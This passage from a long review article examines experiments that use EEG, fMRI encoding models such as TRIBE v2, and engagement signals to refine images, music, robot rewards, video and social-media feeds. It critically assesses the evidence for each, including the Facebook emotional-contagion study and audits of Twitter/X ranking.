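With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that users rated as satisfactory rose from 64.8% for the first image to 92.4% for the final one. Five people rated the images by hand, so the figures don't rely on the decoder to measure satisfaction. But Zhang and colleagues compared only the first image with the last. They had no control group whose images the system refined every time, and none with sham signals, such as EEG from a different trial. Without such a group, the gain could come from the extra refinement rather than the EEG.

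A rough calculation shows how open the question is. Suppose that rewriting the prompt achieved nothing, so that every new image had the same 64.8% chance of satisfying the user. If the decoder is right 80.7% of the time for both good and bad images, the chance that an image it accepts is satisfactory is

(0.648 × 0.807) / (0.648 × 0.807 + 0.352 × 0.193) ≈ 0.885

Including the few cases that reach the limit of five refinements, about 88% of final images would be satisfactory, so the EEG alone could explain most of the gain.

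Now suppose instead that the EEG was useless and the system simply rewrote every prompt five times. If each rewrite fixed 26% of the remaining bad images and spoiled none of the good ones, the final rate would be

1 − 0.352 × 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.92

Refinement alone could also explain the result. The team tested six other generators, and the first calculation can be repeated for each of them.

| Image generator | First image satisfactory | Final image satisfactory | Expected if only the EEG helped |
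|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 19% |
| Wan2.2 | 33.3% | 65.2% | 65% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Seedream 3.0 | 55.2% | 92.4% | 83% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 92.4% | 88% |

For five of the seven generators, the system did better than the EEG alone would predict, and for Stable Diffusion XL it did almost three times as well. Rewriting the prompts probably contributed. We don't know how much the EEG added, because rewriting alone could account for every result if it fixed enough images.

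The researchers argue that scores rose steadily over five rounds because the EEG provided a "consistent optimization gradient". Repeated criticism and rewriting would produce the same rise without EEG. An experiment could settle this by comparing three groups: one with real EEG, one that receives the same number of refinements at random, and one whose images the system always refines five times.

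The interface could be valuable even if it worked no better than a "try again" button, because some people cannot press one. But the team has not yet tested it on anyone with a speech or motor impairment.

### Error signals as a robot's reward

The image generator's own parameters never changed. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the error-related potentials described earlier altered what the machine learned.

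Researchers first need a decoder for these responses. Two studies by the same group used public recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Their decoders estimated the probability *p* that a person had just perceived an error, and for most people they were right 70% to 90% of the time.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* compared three rewards for training a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles to a goal. The first was a sparse reward that gave points for finishing the task and deducted points for collisions, so the arm received little guidance along the way. The second added detailed, hand-designed points for staying close to an ideal path. The third added 1 − *p* to the sparse reward, so the arm scored more when the decoder found little sign of a perceived error.

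Late in training, the sparse-reward arm never succeeded, while the brain-signal arm succeeded 39% of the time and the hand-designed-reward arm 54%. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the brain-signal arm. Its paths were no more efficient than those of the sparse-reward arm.

In the follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, the team changed the formula to

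total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

With this version, a decoder that is completely unsure (*p* = 0.5) adds nothing. The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts.

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Giving the brain signal a moderate weight improved the arm's performance, but with a heavy weight the arm performed worse than with no brain signal. The researchers suggest that too much weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm overly cautious. In the first study, however, the heaviest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two studies used different reward formulas and training lengths, so neither gives a general rule for how heavily to weight the signal.

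More seriously, nobody watched the simulated arm. The researchers replayed stored EEG from people who had watched a different robot, and neither paper explains how they matched those recordings to the arm's actions. If they played the recordings in an arbitrary order, the reward had no connection to what the arm was doing, and any improvement must have another cause. If they played an error response whenever the arm made a mistake, the simulator had already detected the mistake and the EEG only added noise to that information. A control with shuffled recordings would help distinguish these cases. The studies show that a learning algorithm can tolerate a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that a robot would learn the same things from live human reactions.

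### Music that follows the listener's brain signals

Emotion is the main purpose of many music systems, and composers know a lot about how to express it. For example, fast, loud music sounds more excited, and major keys sound happier to listeners used to Western music.

Researchers distinguish perceived emotion, which a listener hears in a piece of music, from induced emotion, which the listener feels in response. A song may sound sorrowful and still comfort someone. A system meant to improve a person's mood has to change induced emotion, but perceived emotion is much easier to study.

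*AffectMachine-Pop* (Agres, Dash and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that composes retro pop at any chosen valence and arousal. The researchers played 39 excerpts, each about half a minute long, to 24 people and asked what emotion each excerpt expressed. The program's settings accounted for 93% of the variation in average valence ratings and 86% of the variation in average arousal ratings, though averaging hides differences between listeners. Music meant to be both calm and very pleasant came across as only moderately pleasant. The researchers did not ask how the music made people feel and left that to future work.

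*MindMelody* tries to change the listener's state. Its decoder estimates valence and arousal from EEG, and a language model turns the estimate into a plan for tempo, texture and loudness, drawing on a collection of about 1,000 entries from music therapy and psychology. A music generator then produces a ten-second clip, and the system measures the listener again. It sets the next target with the rule

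next target = current estimate + α × (goal − current estimate)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the goal for valence is 0.8, the current estimate is 0.4 and α is 0.5, the next clip aims for 0.6. The system leads the listener towards the goal in steps.

In a pilot study, each participant tried four kinds of music without knowing which was which: a playlist chosen by a person, music generated from text alone, music generated from text plus a fixed estimate of the listener's state, and music from the full system. Participants rated the full system slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 versus 4.01 out of 5), although the playlist sounded more natural. Measured valence rose by 0.22 with the full system and by 0.18 with the playlist.

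Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people took part, so readers cannot judge how reliable these small differences are. The rise in valence was estimated from EEG, so music that changed the brain signal without improving anyone's mood would score just as well. This is the proxy problem from the formal models. The helpfulness ratings are better evidence because they came from the listeners. But no condition used sham EEG, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the music helped because it responded to the listener or because it was better music.

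Much simpler equipment can run a similar loop. In *EE-Motion*, Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues (2026) connected a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four EEG channels, directly to a web browser. The user selects up to ten favorite tracks. The system then calculates valence from frontal alpha asymmetry and arousal from the ratio of beta to alpha waves, and uses both to recommend tracks.

The team showed that the system could update its recommendations in less than an eighth of a second, and that adapting standard recommenders to work this way did not significantly reduce their accuracy on existing listening records. They did not test whether the recommendations suited anyone's mood, and they describe their two indices as proxies rather than validated measures of emotion. Users can also skip the headband and drag a cursor to the mood they want. Comparing the two methods would be useful, because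 if people liked the cursor's recommendations just as much, the EEG would add little except convenience.

Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues tested whether such an EEG signal follows emotion and found that it did not. They placed electrodes on the foreheads of 22 volunteers and asked them to make themselves feel happy or sad, for instance by recalling a memory. Each person completed 16 trials of 30 seconds each while a program turned their EEG into music. A higher valence reading produced brighter-sounding harmonies, and a higher arousal reading raised the tempo from about 100 to as much as 200 beats per minute. If the volunteers changed their mood and the EEG reflected it, the signal should have differed between happy and sad trials.

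The signal hardly differed between trials in which participants tried to feel happy and those in which they tried to feel sad. The model estimated a difference of −0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.051 to 0.005. The instructed emotion and its development over time explained 0.40% of the variance in the signal. Differences between individual trials explained 17%, and 76% remained unexplained. Musical training made more difference than the instructed emotion.

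The confidence interval is narrow, so the study's small size is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. EEG may still contain information about mood, however. The volunteers may have failed to change their feelings, and the researchers did not ask them during the trials how they felt. The 14 seconds of silence before each trial may also have been too short, since recovering from an emotion can take two minutes or more. The music's own effect on the brain could have masked the effect of the volunteers' efforts.

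The processing may also have hidden part of the effect. The program repeatedly rescaled the signal to its lowest and highest values over the previous 20 seconds, so if someone became happy and stayed happy, the difference would gradually disappear. The final score also averaged valence with arousal, so the null result does not test frontal alpha asymmetry alone. It applies to one way of turning two channels into an emotion score, although EE-Motion calculates its indices in a broadly similar way.

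### Testing whether a loop changes people

Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend a yoked control, which would also suit the other systems. One person hears music generated from their own EEG, and a second person hears the same music, so it responds only to the first. If the first person's mood improves more, the closed loop itself has an effect, but if both improve equally, the music works and the brain signal is unnecessary.

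Such a study would need far more people than these experiments had. Detecting an average difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally considered small, takes about 200 people even when each person tries both conditions. The image and music experiments that report their sample size had between 5 and 24 people. An effect that small could still matter to a company with millions of users.

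It is hard to know whether laboratory results overstate or understate what a product could do. Volunteers sit still, follow instructions and often let researchers put electrode gel on their scalps, which gives cleaner signals than a headset worn on a bus would. They also know they are being measured and usually want the experiment to work. But the shopping and image experiments each recorded people for no more than about two hours, while a company could collect months of data from each customer and keep adjusting its decoder to that person.

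The experiments also do not test the main prediction of the formal models, because none of them let a system learn from live reactions how to change a person. The image interface's models stayed fixed during use, EE-Motion recommends music without retraining, and the 22-person study used fixed musical rules. *MindMelody* adjusts its next target but does not learn a long-term strategy. Only the robot arms learned from brain signals, and they used recordings instead of live signals.

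A direct test would let a system learn from one group's live readings over several weeks, while a comparison group used the same system without the readings. Researchers would assess people's tastes and moods before the experiment, at its end, and some weeks after everyone stopped using the system. They would have to ask participants about their tastes and moods as well as take readings, because a decoder's reading could change while the person's feelings did not. None of the studies of live participants described here reports a follow-up after the sessions ended.

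## Experiments that design images and video to produce a chosen brain response

Researchers can train an encoding model on volunteers' brain recordings, then use it to search for images or video that should produce a chosen response in people they have never measured. Unlike a system that adapts to live signals, this method needs no sensor on the viewer.

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers show volunteers a large number of images or videos in an fMRI scanner and train a model to predict the recorded activity from the content.
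2. They choose a target, such as high activity in an area that responds to faces.
3. They search for content that the model predicts will hit the target, either by scoring existing images or by steering an image generator.
4. They show the results to people in a scanner, ideally people whose recordings did not help train the model, and check whether the response occurs.

Only the first and last steps need a scanner. A company could reuse somebody else's model and skip the last step.

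Neuroscientists developed the method to learn what different parts of the brain respond to. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used it to make images that activated neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. In 2024, Tuckute and colleagues similarly chose sentences that raised or lowered activity in the language areas of new volunteers' brains.

### Images made for particular brain areas

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the method to human vision. They ran movie clips through a network that others had trained to recognize objects in photographs, and took about 78,000 numbers per frame from its layers. They then found the weights on these numbers that best predicted the brain responses of people who had watched the same clips.

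Each image started as random noise. A program calculated how small changes to the image would alter the predicted response, made changes that raised that response, and repeated this 2,500 times. The images for face areas came to contain eyes and mouths, and those for scene areas resembled streets and buildings.

The researchers then scanned two people while they looked at images made for five different brain areas. Four of the five areas responded most strongly to the images made for them. The difference was statistically significant in three areas for one person and in one area for the other. The researchers also made images based on average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three of the five target areas responded significantly more strongly to the images made for them, so the method can exploit features that different people's brains share. Since the comparison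 was with images made for other areas, the result doesn't show that a synthetic face activates the face area more than an ordinary photograph of a face would.

### NeuroVolve and the amygdala

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, made that comparison with photographs, and chose a target outside the visual system. They trained their encoding models on a public dataset of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. Their image generator takes an embedding, a list of 12,288 numbers that describes an image's content. The search changes those numbers instead of the pixels. If *q* is the embedding and Φ(*q*)ᵥ is the predicted response at point *v* in the target area *R*, the quantity to maximize is the average

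*m*(*q*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ Φ(*q*)ᵥ

where the sum runs over all the points in *R*. Each step moves the embedding slightly in the direction that raises this average fastest:

*q* ← *q* + η∇*m*(*q*)

Here η sets the size of the step, and the team used a refined version of this rule. Reversing the sign suppresses activity in an area instead. The same search can raise activity in one area while lowering it in another. When the team searched for images that would produce high activity in a face area and low activity in a scene area, the results were faces on plain backgrounds.

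A search like this may find an image that exploits an error in the encoding model instead of one that activates the brain, much as a recommender can end up rewarding jaw clenches. The generator can also lose the effect when it turns the embedding into a picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate validation model that used different image features, took the finished picture as input, and did not steer the search. If the predicted response rises in both models, the rise is less likely to come from an error in the first.

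The validation model can't reveal errors that both models share, and both were trained on data from the same eight people looking at the same kind of photograph. In the amygdala experiment, the team also used the validation model to pick the final images, so a high score from it was partly a result of that selection. Only new scans could check the results independently.

The amygdala is a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion and in conditions such as anxiety and depression. To find images that would affect people other than the eight they had modeled, the team averaged the predictions of all eight models. They scored 72,000 photographs this way and picked 65 with a predicted response near the average. From each photograph they ran two searches, one for images that would raise the predicted response and one for images that would lower it. They stopped each search at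 the first point that reached 95% of the largest predicted change, because later images tended to look alike.

The team scanned seven new volunteers and discarded one person's data because of head movement. The other six each saw 325 images twice, in five sets of 65.

| Set of 65 images | How the team obtained it | Amygdala response compared with the near-average photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-average photographs | Predicted response closest to zero | (baseline) |
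| Best natural photographs | Highest predicted response of 72,000 | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
| Lowest natural photographs | Lowest predicted response of 72,000 | Lower (*p* = 0.002) |
| Images optimized upward | Search from the near-average photographs | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
| Images optimized downward | Search from the near-average photographs | Lower, but not significantly (*p* = 0.088) |

The images optimized to raise the brain response did so even in people whose brain data the models had not been trained on, but they did not raise it more than the best natural photographs did (*p* = 0.87 for the difference). A platform with millions of clips might therefore do just as well by scoring the clips it already has. A generator would be more useful to an advertiser who wants to alter a particular picture, although here the images optimized to raise the response mostly became faces with strong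 expressions, such as smiles and open mouths. Those optimized to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles.

The smiles also make the result harder to interpret. Higher amygdala activity could mean that someone feels pleasure, fear or interest in a face, and the experiment measured only brain activity.

The team calculated the very small *p*-values by averaging the six volunteers' responses to each image and then comparing the sets of 65 images. The test therefore shows that similar images would probably have the same effect on these six people, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people in the wider population would respond. The volunteers also saw images from the same set in blocks of 14, three seconds apart, and the blood response to each image lasts longer than three seconds. The analysis tries to separate the overlapping responses, but any overlap that remained would make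 the *p*-values too small.

Optimizing images for one brain area also did not determine how other areas responded. The images optimized to increase amygdala activity and the best photographs had similar effects on the amygdala, but they produced significantly different responses in 78 of 378 brain areas. The optimized images drew stronger responses in some areas that process color and shape, perhaps because of their bright colors and textures.

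Chen and colleagues also made images tailored to each of the eight people in the dataset. For each person and visual area, they generated 1,000 images and kept the 50 with the highest scores from that person's validation model. In all six areas tested, images made for the same person resembled each other more than they resembled images made for other people. For the face area, for example, one person's images often showed young children, while another's showed groups of adults. The team did not scan these people again to test the images, but they report that in earlier work, images tailored to a person drew stronger responses from that person in some visual areas than images tailored to other people.

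### Searching for video

Video is harder to optimize than still images because motion and timing add many more possibilities. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by searching over text prompts. Each prompt is a list of choices, such as the subject, mood, lighting and camera movement. A program generates images or videos from 20 prompts, scores them with an encoding model and keeps the best 30% of the prompts. It then makes new prompts by combining those it kept and randomly changing some of their choices. To save computing time, the program first uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image, then another 200 to find the best way to animate it for two seconds.

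The method generated faces when targeting a face area and coherent motion when targeting a motion area. The predicted responses to its videos matched or exceeded the strongest predicted responses to real clips. Movement raised the predicted response by 0.61 units in the motion area and 0.14 in the face area, compared with a still version of the video's first frame. When the researchers started from a picture of two stacked plasticine discs and targeted an area involved in social perception, the discs developed face-like features and began to interact.

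A search over prompts needs only a generator that accepts text and a model that scores the output, so it could work with a commercial video generator whose internal workings are secret. A gradient-based method like NeuroVolve's failed on video in the team's tests, producing clips that scored below the average real clip.

But all these scores are predictions from the same model that guided the search, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting that model's errors. NeuroVolve's validation model was meant to reduce this problem. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may reflect the model's biases and that researchers still need to test them on people in a scanner.

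### TRIBE v2

Few companies could afford to collect hundreds of hours of brain scans, but a free model may make that unnecessary. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (March 26, 2026) announced the free release of an encoding model, which predicts brain responses to video, sound and language. Meta presented it as a tool for testing ideas in neuroscience without scanning people for every experiment, and as a step toward treatments for neurological disorders. The license allows only non-commercial use.

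TRIBE v2 passes its input through three existing AI models, one each for video, audio and text. Another network then combines their outputs over a 100-second window and predicts activity once a second at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) also describes predictions for structures below the surface, but these are two to three times less accurate.

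The training data came from only 25 people, who spent about 452 hours in scanners watching films, television and short clips or listening to stories. Another 695 people supplied the data for testing. Some reports don't separate the two groups. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, for example, gives all 720 people as the training set.

On the highest-quality test recordings, the predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical person's scan. A model can outperform a real scan because a single scan is noisy. A correlation of 0.4 still leaves about five-sixths of the variation unexplained.

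In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested TRIBE v2 with flickering patterns, tones and moving dots. In real brains, different points in the visual cortex respond to different positions in view, and different points in the auditory cortex respond to different pitches. Strawa found neither map in the model's predictions. The missing position map is unsurprising because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole frame before making predictions. The model did place responses to motion correctly. Of the 1% of points with the strongest predicted preference for motion, 22% fell in a motion area that covers 0.42% of the cortex.

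### Tools for marketers and creators

Four days after the release, *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO*, by the search marketing specialist Yesilyurt (2026), introduced NeuralSEO, a tool for making web pages more attractive to readers. A language model writes 10 to 20 possible titles for a page, and NeuralSEO ranks them by the brain activity that TRIBE v2 predicts. It also scores opening paragraphs for "hook strength" and "retention", and cuts a screenshot of search results into parts to score each one, which Yesilyurt compares to eye-tracking. Separate scores can't show which part would attract the most attention when all of them appear together, and Strawa's results suggest that the model could not predict this from the whole page either.

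*TRIBE2* is meant to predict where a video will lose viewers, and *Ad Brain Scorer* compares advertisements on seven predicted "brain scores". NeuroPeer, a marketing tool, has more than 18 measures, including a "Hook Score" based on predicted activity during the first three seconds in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deep in the brain. Yet according to its description, NeuroPeer calculates its measures from the 20,484 points on the brain's surface, which do not include that area.

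In *Meta Built a Brain Simulator* (Ethan, 2026), a video creator describes a complete optimization procedure. He scores each short video second by second, rewrites the moments with low predicted brain activity, and scores the video again. He publishes only when every moment passes a threshold. The threshold is based on the assumption that viewers scroll away when predicted brain activity is low.

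Yesilyurt calls the scores experimental and says they don't guarantee better search rankings. NeuroPeer does not guarantee marketing results, and notes that commercial use of TRIBE v2 requires an agreement with Meta. Neither developer presents a test of whether content with higher scores gets more clicks or sales, though NeuroPeer cites research in which measured brain activity predicted how large audiences would behave.

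### Why measured responses may succeed where predicted ones fail

That research is called neuroforecasting. Scientists scan a small group of people as they hear songs or read proposals, then check whether the group's brain activity predicts what a much larger population chooses. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reviews several successes. In 2012, Berns and Moore predicted the popularity of songs. In 2017, Genevsky and colleagues predicted which crowdfunding projects would succeed, and Scholz and colleagues predicted which *New York Times* articles people would share. Activity in reward areas was important in all three studies. In some neuroforecasting research, brain activity predicts outcomes better than people's stated preferences do.

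Sahu and Pandey tested whether predicted activity could do the same job. In July 2026, they reported running TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and comparing its predictions with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the moments viewers return to. They summarized the predicted activity in each second as

*e*ₜ = √(average of *P*²ₜᵥ over all points *v*)

where *P*ₜᵥ is the predicted response at point *v* in second *t*. A high value means that the model predicts strong responses across the brain's surface.

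Viewers often replay the start of a video, and predicted responses often fade as a clip goes on, so the two curves can match even if neither reflects what happens at particular moments. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth trend to each curve, subtracted it, and correlated what remained. The average correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15), so they found no clear link. Loudness alone did about as well, at 0.040.

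They then tried other ways to get a useful signal. Separate readings from visual, auditory and other brain networks did not work, nor did readings from areas on the brain's surface involved in valuing things. Another model, trained to predict replays from the full pattern of brain activity, reached a correlation of 0.47, but a model that ignored the brain and predicted the average replay curve of the other videos did equally well. With a stricter correction for timing, the brain-based predictions matched a video's own replay curve no better than those of unrelated videos (0.14 against 0.15). Without these checks, a developer could easily mistake the 0.47 correlation for evidence that the brain score worked.

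The test does not rule out a small effect. If the true correlation were 0.15, the top of the interval, and both quantities were normally distributed, choosing the moment with the highest predicted response out of 100 would raise replays by about 2.51 × 0.15 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations on average. A large platform would value such a gain. Replays are also only one kind of behavior, and people may replay a moment because they missed something. The researchers also found no link with views or likes, but all their videos were already popular, which makes it hard to detect what separates hits from failures.

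Several differences could explain why neuroforecasting works and this test did not. The neuroforecasting studies of songs, projects and articles compared whole items, while the main YouTube test compared moments within a video. Those studies also relied partly on reward areas below the brain's surface, which the released model's output does not cover. Finally, a scan adds new information from real people, including how their reactions differ, while the model calculates its predicted response entirely from the content. Sahu and Pandey suspect that training on group data also averages out the differences between people that would predict behavior. To test part of this idea, they built separate models for four people and measured how closely the predicted responses agreed. Agreement between viewers' measured brain activity had tracked audience preferences in earlier research, but agreement between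 the predicted responses did not predict replays either.

Predicted brain activity carries some information about human behavior. In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) used it to predict how likely people are to recognize a short video later. The predictions correlated with people's actual memory at 0.54 on one set of videos and 0.42 on another. But TRIBE v2, the model that predicted the brain activity, relies partly on features from an ordinary video model, and those features alone scored 0.59 and 0.37. Adding the brain stage therefore hurt on the first set, where Rodrigues had planned to show that it would help, and helped on the second. If a marketer's brain score works, much of that success may come from ordinary video analysis.

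Even reliable neuroforecasting would not show that raising a brain response makes content succeed. People who find an article useful may both show more reward activity and be more likely to share it. If a designer raises reward activity another way, such as by adding a smiling face, the article does not become more useful, and people may not share it more.

### Influence on people who provide no data

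In the amygdala experiment, recordings from eight people were enough to design images that affected six others. The team scanned those six only to check the result. Outside the laboratory, a viewer would be unable to opt out by removing a sensor or withholding brain data, and might never learn that a brain model had shaped the content. A law that protects people mainly by controlling data about them might therefore fail to protect that viewer.

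A lack of brain scans from a particular person limits how well the content can fit them. NeuroVolve's personal models required thousands of scanned responses from each individual. d'Ascoli and colleagues improved TRIBE v2's predictions for new people by retraining it on up to an hour of each person's scans. Without such data, a designer can target only the typical brain. A platform could combine predictions for the typical brain with a user's viewing history, but none of these studies tried it.

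Nobody has shown that content optimized to produce a chosen brain response changes what people do. The scanner studies measured brain responses to still images over a few seconds, and researchers have yet to scan anyone watching NEvo's videos. The YouTube test looked at existing videos, so it can't show what would happen if a company pushed predicted brain activity well beyond its usual range. Researchers also don't know whether people would get used to such content after seeing it for weeks.

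A randomized experiment could test this by showing each person one of three versions of the same videos. Editors would revise one version to raise predicted brain activity, revise another using only ordinary video features, and leave the third unchanged. Researchers would compare what each group watched, shared and bought, and ask people how they felt. The version based on ordinary features is needed because, in Rodrigues's study, those features sometimes predicted behavior better than the brain model did.

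## Field experiments on feeds, engagement and emotion

Social media feeds are the closest real-world test of sustained optimization on people. Their ranking systems learn from clicks, replies and viewing time rather than pulse or brain waves, but they have done so for years with billions of users. Researchers have run experiments on how these feeds affect people's feelings and opinions. Most of the experiments moved, added or hid posts without changing the feed's objective, while a few compared or changed objectives. Some measured moods that may have passed within minutes, and others looked for lasting changes.

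### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread between friends online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results. For one group, Facebook left out some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

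The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts, which contained more than 122 million words in total. For every ten thousand words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones per ten thousand. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small. Kramer and colleagues argue that effects this small still matter at Facebook's scale, because even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

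The experiment measured words, which may not match feelings. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any worse. The researchers argue that people weren't simply copying their friends, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positive words. But tact could explain that too, since people may feel freer to share good news when their friends don't seem upset. The team did not check whether the effect outlasted the experiment.

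The experiment is now best known for the dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its research ethics program did not cover the project, because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In July 2014, the journal that had published the paper printed an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Verma. She noted that US rules on human research did not bind Facebook as a private company, but was concerned that the company may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

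Kramer and colleagues also pointed out that software did the filtering, so no researcher read anyone's posts. That protected users' data, but the company still changed their feeds to see whether their emotions would change.

### What engagement ranking selects

An engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of this ranking with 806 users. PNAS Nexus published the paper in 2025.

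A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each participant, while covering the page so that the participant could not read the tweets yet. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

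Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier by 0.27. Readers also felt slightly more sad, anxious and happy, by about 0.1 each. For political tweets, the increase in readers' anger was larger, at 0.37. The algorithm's selection also made people feel worse about the opposing political side.

Participants said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than those in a chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic ranking.

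Each person rated tweets from both feeds, so differences between people can't explain these results. But the ratings describe momentary reactions to single tweets, including some that people would normally scroll past. The audit compared the tweets that two ranking rules select and didn't measure how using either one for months would affect someone.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement algorithm's. However, it reduced hostility mainly by leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want might therefore strengthen their existing views. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about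 half of it, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result.

Replies may help explain why engagement ranking shows people things they do not want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to boost posts expressing values they ranked lower (−0.15).

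People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. According to code Twitter released in 2023, its algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this feedback loop directly, and their data on replies are sparse. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a repeat study Republicans showed a slight match instead.

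A reply, like a racing pulse, does not show whether the person was glad to see the post.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

An experiment on X in the summer of 2024 tested whether changing the posts in a feed changes how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

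After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts. People answered short surveys inside the feed about how they felt at that moment, and a longer survey the day after the experiment. The table shows the differences from the control groups on scales from 0 to 100.

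| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. In the final survey, the groups no longer differed significantly in anger or sadness, so the researchers think the change in mood was brief. That survey asked people to rate on a five-step scale how often they had felt each emotion during the past week, and it may have been too coarse to detect a small difference. The change in warmth lasted at least until the next day, but the 95% confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody measured it again.

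The extension added only about 11 posts a day to the feeds with more hostile posts, while participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day. It chose the extra posts at random from those that had appeared in other participants' feeds and suited the person's political side. A system that learned which posts angered a particular person might have a larger effect with the same number of posts.

About three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes also had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. A company that tracked only those figures would have seen little sign that its users were getting angrier. X's objective stayed the same throughout, because the extension altered each feed only after X's algorithm had produced it.

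### Trials lasting weeks and months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- one moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
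- another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage;
- a third added news from credible sources across the political spectrum;
- a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties;
- the last replaced them with posts that defied stereotypes about the parties.

On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers' broader index of hostility between parties changed by 0.027 standard deviations. That change was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the team tested ten main outcomes, so it could be due to chance. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

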